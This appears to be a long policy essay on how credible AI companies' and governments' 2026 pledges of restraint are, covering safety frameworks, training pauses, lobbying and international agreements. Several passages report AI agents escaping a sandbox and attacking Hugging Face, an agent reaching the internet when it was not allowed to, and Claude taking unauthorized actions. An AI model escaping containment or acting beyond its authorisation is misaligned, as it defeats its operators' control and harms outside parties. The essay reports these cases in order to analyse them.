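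### Anthropic's promise to stop

The most demanding of the older promises was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It sorted models into levels of danger, based on the safety levels used in biology laboratories, and specified safeguards for each level. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Except in extreme emergencies, this commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

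Anthropic then widened the exceptions in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. The new version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next safeguard level to exclude theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems. The policy still led Anthropic to apply that level's stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them.

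Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic now says it will put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks. It kept a narrower promise to delay development when it has a significant lead and the danger is serious. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead.

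The people who wrote the policy gave two reasons for the change. The first was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The second was that AI changes too fast for rigid promises, which can tie a company to measures that no longer help. They thought it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, without making every change hard. They accepted that a vaguer policy makes it easier for a company to justify to itself what it already wants to do.

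The first argument is sound, since a sincere company in the assurance game would reason the same way. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. The promise was easy to make then because no model was close to the level at which Anthropic would have had to stop. By 2026 keeping it might have required the company to stop, and Anthropic withdrew it, which is an example of the commitment problem described earlier.

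The new version is in one way more believable to a rival than the old one, because Anthropic can more easily keep a promise to use up its lead than a promise to fall behind.

In April 2025, OpenAI also added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

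Clauses like these make each company's safeguards depend on the least careful of its rivals. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has a 10 percent chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Such a release would let the company, and every other company with the same clause, loosen its own safeguards.

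### How well companies kept smaller promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models and protection against theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was just over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen at zero.

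A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero. The figures therefore measure how much outsiders could confirm, and companies may have done more.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to a pledge of restraint. The signatories, eventually twenty of them, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to define in these frameworks which risks were intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the summit, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

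Publishing a framework also fulfills only the first part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with standards from other dangerous industries, and none scored above 35 percent.

### A chatbot held back

The best early evidence of Anthropic's restraint is that it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly gained a huge audience. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when it thought the chatbot was no longer far ahead of what the public could already use.

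CSET's 2023 report on costly signals used the release of language models as one of its three case studies. The report said that the launch of ChatGPT had spurred other companies to rush and cut corners, while Anthropic, in launching its own model, had made its concern for safety more credible by accepting a loss of future revenue, which CSET classed as an instalment cost.

Anthropic's delay was good evidence that it did not want to start a race, because waiting would have been especially damaging to a company that did. Anthropic chose to wait, and it could not win back the months in which ChatGPT became a household name. But it was then a small company with almost no revenue to protect, so the delay is weaker evidence of what it would do once it had public shareholders.

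The report also became part of a dispute at OpenAI, where Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the board. According to The New York Times, Sam Altman complained to her that the report criticized OpenAI while praising its rival, and told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Senior figures discussed whether to remove her from the board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

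The board did not cite the report as its reason, and the two sides had other disputes. Still, Altman evidently thought public credit for restraint was worth arguing over.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

OpenAI acted on a commitment in its Preparedness Framework when its own tests suggested that a model had reached the defined trigger. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required (first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI did not invoke the framework's exception for rivals.

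Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. For two weeks, it had stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

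OpenAI had a reason to stop besides Astra. In July, its agents had escaped from a *sandbox*, a closed testing environment, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but its announcement lists the attack as one of the two developments behind the slowdown.

The pause was real but limited. Other research and product work continued, and OpenAI stressed that it was not pausing all training. Altman said the next model would still come soon and that the pause would affect later ones (Liu (刘) (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai). OpenAI's head of safety, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*).

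On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the critical threshold and described the safeguards for its release. By 10 September, OpenAI was selling a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on Astra. About five weeks passed between the first warning and a commercial product. Although that may have been enough time to make the model safe to release, and the framework requires safeguards rather than a particular delay, OpenAI gave up little time.

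A second escape followed on 20 September, when an agent that was not supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then attacking its own system to look for others (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It also abandoned the affected training run and said it would start a new one (Beijing Business Today [北京商报], 2026, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*). OpenAI cannot recover the time and computing power it spent on that run.

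Even a company determined to win the AI race would probably stop after its agents had broken into other people's computers. It would want to avoid lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, and it couldn't make much use of models it couldn't control. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI wants joint restraint, though they are some evidence that it follows its own rules when those rules set a clear test.

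How quickly OpenAI resumed may also matter legally. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, argues that OpenAI gave state attorneys general commitments covering this kind of decision (Not For Private Gain (2026)).

Liu also noted that some observers suspected companies could use "paused for safety" to explain a training run that had gone badly, and that outsiders can't easily tell such an excuse from a real safety pause. OpenAI had some reason to want an excuse that month, because investors were reportedly disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. On the other hand, a company that is already behind loses more by pausing.

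OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is weaker evidence than it first appears. Altman gave safety as the reason, but The New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Markets were also unsettled, and SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its own offering. OpenAI had never announced a date, so nobody can say how long the delay is (Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The company can still go public later, perhaps at a higher share price.

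### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

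Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, starting in April (Fortune (2026)). Product teams meanwhile stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security goals before returning to its old work. This hurt Anthropic somewhat with customers, but a company that planned to race would also want to stop rivals from stealing its models.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is better evidence. Anthropic put off *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to The Straits Times, the company said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in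 its internal systems.

Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether the delay was real. One suggested, in a reply to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose the company if it were secretly racing ahead after such a public statement. A third thought that a fake pause now would lose Anthropic its reputation for very little gain, and that the time to worry was the last few months before superintelligence.

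The third reader's point also limits what the delay can prove. Even a genuine six-week delay, like a small first step in Kydd's model, might come from a company that meant to race when it mattered most.

### Sorting the costs

The table sorts these acts into sunk costs, which a company pays at once, and instalment costs, which it pays over time.

| What the company did | Kind of cost | Did it follow an incident? | Why a company that meant to race might also do it |
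|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, July to August | Sunk | Yes, and its own rules required it to slow work on Astra | To regain control of its models |
| OpenAI spent about 20 percent more computing power on parts of training, to monitor its models | Instalment | Yes | To prevent another escape |
| OpenAI stopped training again and abandoned a run, September | Sunk | Yes | To limit legal and political damage |
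| OpenAI put off selling shares | Unclear | It was already leaning that way | To wait for a better market |
| Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security, from April | Instalment | It began before Anthropic disclosed any | To protect its models from theft |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Sunk | No, according to Anthropic | To fill a gap between runs, or to win trust cheaply |
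| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models in research | Instalment | No | To win trust cheaply, since it can end the wait |

None of these acts binds the company that took it, because the company could speed up again without a financial penalty. At most, it would lose some of its reputation.

Delays are still better signals than payments of the same size, because lost time hurts an insincere company more than a sincere one. Anthropic's delay is therefore the most informative act in the table, if outsiders can confirm that it happened.

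Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up about half its lead. That is much more than a gesture, though most of the loss would disappear if OpenAI's own pauses delayed it by a similar amount.

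The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. If Anthropic's researchers lost all that help for 14 days, they would fall about a week behind. But they keep their older models during the wait and lose only the extra help from the newest one, so the true delay is probably shorter. By the same reasoning, the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone would set a developer back by at most about 30 to 45 days.

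A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times interpreted the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure. But a sincere company might also choose the shorter wait until a law assured it that its rivals were waiting too. How Anthropic would act under such a law therefore remains untested.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. They were already recovering before then, as the 8 percent gain implies an earlier price of about $91.50, up from below $83 the week before. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, that others would slow down too, or that better security was worth a six-week delay.

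By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had also completed the largest share offering on record, which raised $81 billion on 19 November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Making the announcement before the sale could have lowered the price Anthropic got for its shares. Because it came eleven days after the sale, it put existing shareholders' wealth at risk but not the $81 billion.

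### Has anything slowed down?

AI progress has not visibly slowed since September. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's Astra, on sale by 10 September, scored 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). OpenAI's next version of Astra roughly matched that score a week later.

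The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate it would have risen by a little over 2 points in two months, but it rose by 5. That doesn't look like a slowdown, though a single jump doesn't prove that progress has doubled in speed, because records always come in jumps.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) supports the same conclusion. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on, so a lower loss is better. Using data OpenAI had just published, METR calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

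Neither measure is a fair test of the September statements. Developers begin work on a model many months before they release it, so the models released in November 2026 came from decisions made before Amodei's first essay. The period METR measured began in early 2026 and was mostly over by September. These figures show how fast AI was advancing when the companies called for a slower pace, but it is too early to tell from them whether the companies meant it.

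Even with next year's figures, someone watching the index could easily miss a delay that Anthropic had carried out in full. If the index rises 14 points a year, a six-week delay would lower it by about 1.6 points at any given time, much less than the single jump in November. The index would be better at showing whether all the leading companies had slowed substantially, for instance if the record barely moved for a year.

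OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since September. Anthropic has paused the general release of further frontier models and held back one model from full internal use. But both companies are still building more powerful systems, which their own statements allow.

### Money and lobbying

The companies and their leaders can also use political spending to support or oppose the rules they say they want. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. Campaign spending is larger and is better evidence of their positions, because donors choose which candidates to help.

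In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. In 2025 Amodei publicly fought an attempt to stop states from regulating AI that offered no federal law in return, as he recalls in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. These actions match what Anthropic says it wants, and they brought it into conflict with the Trump administration, which a company that only wanted to look responsible might have avoided.

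Greg Brockman's political donations are harder to reconcile with his words. He and Altman wrote OpenAI's November essay on limits to superintelligence. Brockman was also a founding donor of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from him, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. The group opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and prefers a single national law. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a group supporting President Trump.

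Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future, and OpenAI has kept its distance from the group. He could want one strict national law while opposing separate state laws, and he may have become more worried since 2025. But Bores's law required much less of developers than the limits Brockman now proposes. If he still funds campaigns against politicians like Bores, that will be better evidence of what he wants than the essay.

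Altman's position on regulation has moved back and forth. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and by 2026 he was open to mandatory testing again. In October, OpenAI asked governments to act urgently on AI, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* included detailed proposals only for cybersecurity, with some for pacing promised "soon".

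Musk spent more than $250 million in 2024 to help elect Trump, who had promised to repeal President Biden's order requiring AI developers to report safety tests. AI was probably not Musk's main reason for backing Trump. The same year, he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. The bill would have covered his own company, xAI, so his support makes his calls for restraint more credible. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for weaker terms and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

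Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections in 2026, mostly to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. This contradicts Meta's words less than Brockman's spending contradicts his, because Meta as a company had not called for slower development. However, its chief AI scientist signed the July statement.

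## How credible are states when they call for AI restraint?

Most of the companies' proposals rely on governments to set and enforce the limits, so it matters how much restraint governments themselves want. A government that calls for restraint may mean restraint by its companies, by other countries, or by its own armed forces and agencies. It gives up the most when it restrains its own forces, and in 2026 governments offered little restraint of this kind.

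### The United States

The American government has asked for less restraint than American companies have. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

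The tone changed, but all three remarks fit a president who wants America to stay ahead of China and will accept safety measures that don't threaten that lead. He also had a reason to sound cautious before the 3 November elections. In a September poll, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development (cited in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

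Between the first two remarks, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

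1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

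The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

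The accord's deadlines, such as having an auditor by the new year, make it easier to check whether companies comply. But a company could meet every deadline and still train its models as fast as it liked. The accord also covers only companies, so the government gave up nothing by signing it. On the same day, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

The accord could lead to a law or help to prevent one. The Super Intelligence Force is the government body that agreed the dates with the companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the force had 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities. Its report would therefore be due around the start of February,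 just after the companies' last deadline.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American text uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Before the summit, economic officials had discussed warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

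A channel for two governments to communicate about AI incidents doesn't slow AI development, but it can help each avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Neither wants to make that mistake, so both gain from telling the truth, and even messages that can't be verified or enforced can be informative. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis.

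Such a channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which may help. The summit produced no major breakthroughs.

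### China's proposals and export controls

At the US-China summit, Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump did and said the technology must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Human control of AI has been China's official position since at least October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. China also used the initiative to ask major powers to be prudent about military AI. In July 2025 China proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai.

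China's 2023 initiative combines a general call for restraint with a more specific request. It opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI, which in practice means American controls on the sale of advanced chips. If the United States lifted these controls, it would remove the main outside limit on China's AI development, and China could build AI faster.

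China does restrain its own companies. Since August 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. This is stricter than anything in the White House Accord, because it is law and applies before release. But the rules are largely about political content, and they exempt research and systems not offered to the public. A laboratory could train a dangerous model for internal use without breaking these rules. The government is also pushing for much wider use of AI, and in 2025 it set a target of over 70 percent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027.

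On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website or an app. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

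These controls would limit who can get Chinese technology but not how fast China builds it. The same is true of American chip controls, so neither country's export rules are evidence that it would hold itself back. The Chinese draft does show that Beijing is willing to make its companies ask permission for security reasons, and Beijing would need that willingness to keep any future agreement.

### A ban on using weapons, but not on building them

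The clearest test of a Chinese call for restraint on military AI came in April 2018, when China told a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons that it wanted to negotiate a short treaty banning the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a complete ban, the Chinese delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use. Under such a treaty, China and every other country could still develop and produce the weapons.

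Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, noted in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that, on the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate without a human pilot.

China's definition made the offer smaller still. In a paper for the meeting, it described a fully autonomous weapon as one that:

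- is lethal;
- works without any human control throughout its task;
- cannot be stopped once it has started;
- kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it doesn't cover a drone with an off switch, even if the drone chooses its own targets. Few generals would want a weapon they couldn't stop and that might kill their own troops, so China was offering to give up something it probably didn't want.

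This doesn't make the offer deceitful, since China stated the limits of its proposal openly and its air force didn't hide the contest. A ban on use can also restrain countries that keep the weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production, and in the Second World War the main powers in Europe kept large stocks of gas but didn't use them on the battlefield, partly because each side expected the other to retaliate.

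A ban on using autonomous weapons would be harder to rely on. Doctors can recognize injuries from a gas attack, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a person approved the target of a drone strike or the software chose it. The same drone may be able to work either way, so a country that had built such weapons could switch to the forbidden mode in the middle of a battle.

The United States and Britain do no better by the same standard. Both opposed negotiating any new treaty on these weapons at the 2018 meeting. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but lets the armed forces develop autonomous weapons after senior officials review them. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to counter China. The American position was more consistent than China's, since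 the United States had never asked for a ban, but it did no more to reassure rivals.

China and the United States have agreed to one narrow limit on their own use of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments probably preferred this anyway, so they gave up little by agreeing to it.

### Britain's compact

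Reports that Britain is seeking an AI agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027, are correct. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
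- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of the four mentions speed, but the first could imply a strict limit. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, said in a letter published the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations". It found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If developers must be able to control their AI, and nobody can show they will be able to control the next generation, they should not build it yet, though Burnham did not draw this conclusion.

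Britain's latest budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, defending against AI-powered cyberattacks and protecting public services. Most of this would be worth buying even if Britain didn't want other countries to slow down, so the spending is weak evidence that it wants restraint.

A law would be better evidence. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Such a law could affect a leading developer, Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. Parliament is pressing it to do more at home. The government has a good reason to wait, because a developer could move its research elsewhere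 to escape a British law. But the delay also means that Britain is asking others to accept limits before it has imposed any itself.

In September, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain has some claim to that role because no British-owned company is racing to lead in AI. But for the same reason, its support for limits is weak evidence of whether the leading countries would accept them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

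### Smaller states

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway issued an international appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. It launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries, including Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in their tests.

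Most of these countries have no frontier developer, so they can support control of frontier models without giving anything up. The Netherlands is an exception because its company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could slow AI development everywhere by limiting ASML's sales. It has kept those machines from China, but limiting sales to all customers would cost the country much more and so be a stronger signal of its commitment to restraint.

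Singapore has been open about not wanting a slowdown. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in a speech that it is too late to ask for a pause while America and China speed up, and proposed a United Nations convention to set safeguards instead (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). "I'm not a believer in putting a halt to AI development," he said (IANS, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026). In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a trial of international AI incident reporting (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

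On 9 November, a group of governments, researchers and companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The declaration opens by calling AI an unprecedented driver of progress (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

| State | What it asks of others | What it accepts for itself | What it has given up |
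|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary controls and audits by companies | Talks and an incident channel with China; human control of nuclear weapons | Nothing so far |
| China | Fewer technological barriers; a ban on using fully autonomous weapons | The same talks, channel and nuclear limit; the weapons ban, if others agree | Some exports, if the draft controls take effect |
| Britain | Four guardrails for developers everywhere | Its own AI law only after an international agreement | Money for testing and cyber defence |
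| Finland, Norway and co-signers | Human control of frontier models | Nothing specific | Nothing so far |
| Singapore | A UN convention and shared incident reports | The same rules as everyone else | Nothing so far |

### Why a state is harder to believe than a company

Governments change more completely than companies do, so type shift is a serious problem. On his first day back in office, Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order on safety tests. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023 under Rishi Sunak. At the Paris summit in February 2025, under Keir Starmer, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration, which China signed. Less than two years later, under Burnham, Britain wants to lead an international agreement. Xi doesn't face elections, so his position may last longer, but he can also reverse it without persuading a parliament or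 a court.

States can also hide more than companies can. When an AI company breaks a promise, its employees can resign and talk to reporters, and its customers can test what it sells. People who work on a secret military programme may go to prison for talking about it, and the programme has no customers. Such secrecy kept the Soviet germ weapons programme largely hidden for nearly two decades. Frontier AI needs large data centres, which are harder to hide than a germ laboratory, but satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing.

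No court can reliably force a powerful state to keep its word. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void. By contrast, a company that ignored a ruling by its own country's courts could lose its assets.

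A government can also restrain its companies while building AI for itself. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told the armed forces to treat military AI as a race and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Eight months later, the White House asked companies to monitor the alignment of their models. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems entirely. Britain and Norway, which both call for human control of AI, agreed in November to work together on computing power and defence as well as safety, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

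None of this is necessarily hypocritical. A government may think that its soldiers will be more careful than a start-up, or that it needs military AI to defend itself. But a rival state cares at least as much about the other side's military AI as about its civilian AI, so rules that exempt the military can't reassure it much.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The most common American argument against restraint is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. Amodei partly agrees. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going and might use powerful AI to dominate everyone else. He thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. He described their lead as a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, and thought chip export controls would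 make it larger.

The argument depends on how much slowing down reduces America's lead. Chinese developers get some of their progress by copying American work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Suppose a third of China's progress depends on American progress. A nine-month delay by American companies would then set China back three months, so the lead would shrink by six months instead of nine. A six-month lead would therefore allow nine months of extra care. The actual share is unknown, and copying also helps China catch up when nobody slows down.

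If China slowed down as well, the United States could slow for much longer. ABC News described a series of possible agreements, each of which Amodei thinks would be harder to reach than the last. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares this to treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

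Nuclear arms control shows how a limit can fail. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement capped missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on the size of training runs might similarly lead developers to improve their models in other ways.

A more basic difficulty is that Amodei wants to keep America's lead, which China has no reason to want. China may see an offer to slow down together while America keeps its lead and its chip controls much as Germany saw Churchill's naval holiday. Tighter controls would give democracies more time to be careful, but also give China more reason to see a slowdown as an attempt to hold it back. An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as chips or a share in the benefits of the most advanced AI.

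Fear of China is also a poor reason to reject measures that barely slow development, such as outside audits and incident reports. And American policy has not always protected the country's lead. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which was far more powerful than the chips American rules had allowed until then, in return for 25 percent of the sales. The government probably would not have made this deal if it believed that a lead of a few months would decide the future.

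A government that refuses to slow down because "China won't stop" may sincerely prefer joint restraint, or it may be using China as an excuse because it wants to win. China can make the same argument about the United States. Offering a joint limit on the pace of AI development, with inspections that include its own military projects, would help show that a government is sincere, because one that only wanted to win would risk its rival accepting.

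## What could bind a developer or a state to its pledge?

Even a sincere promise may need a *commitment device*, an arrangement made now that will penalize breaking the promise or make breaking it impossible. Unlike money already spent, a future penalty can restrain even a company that would prefer to race. But someone has to impose the penalty, and most such arrangements have a way out.

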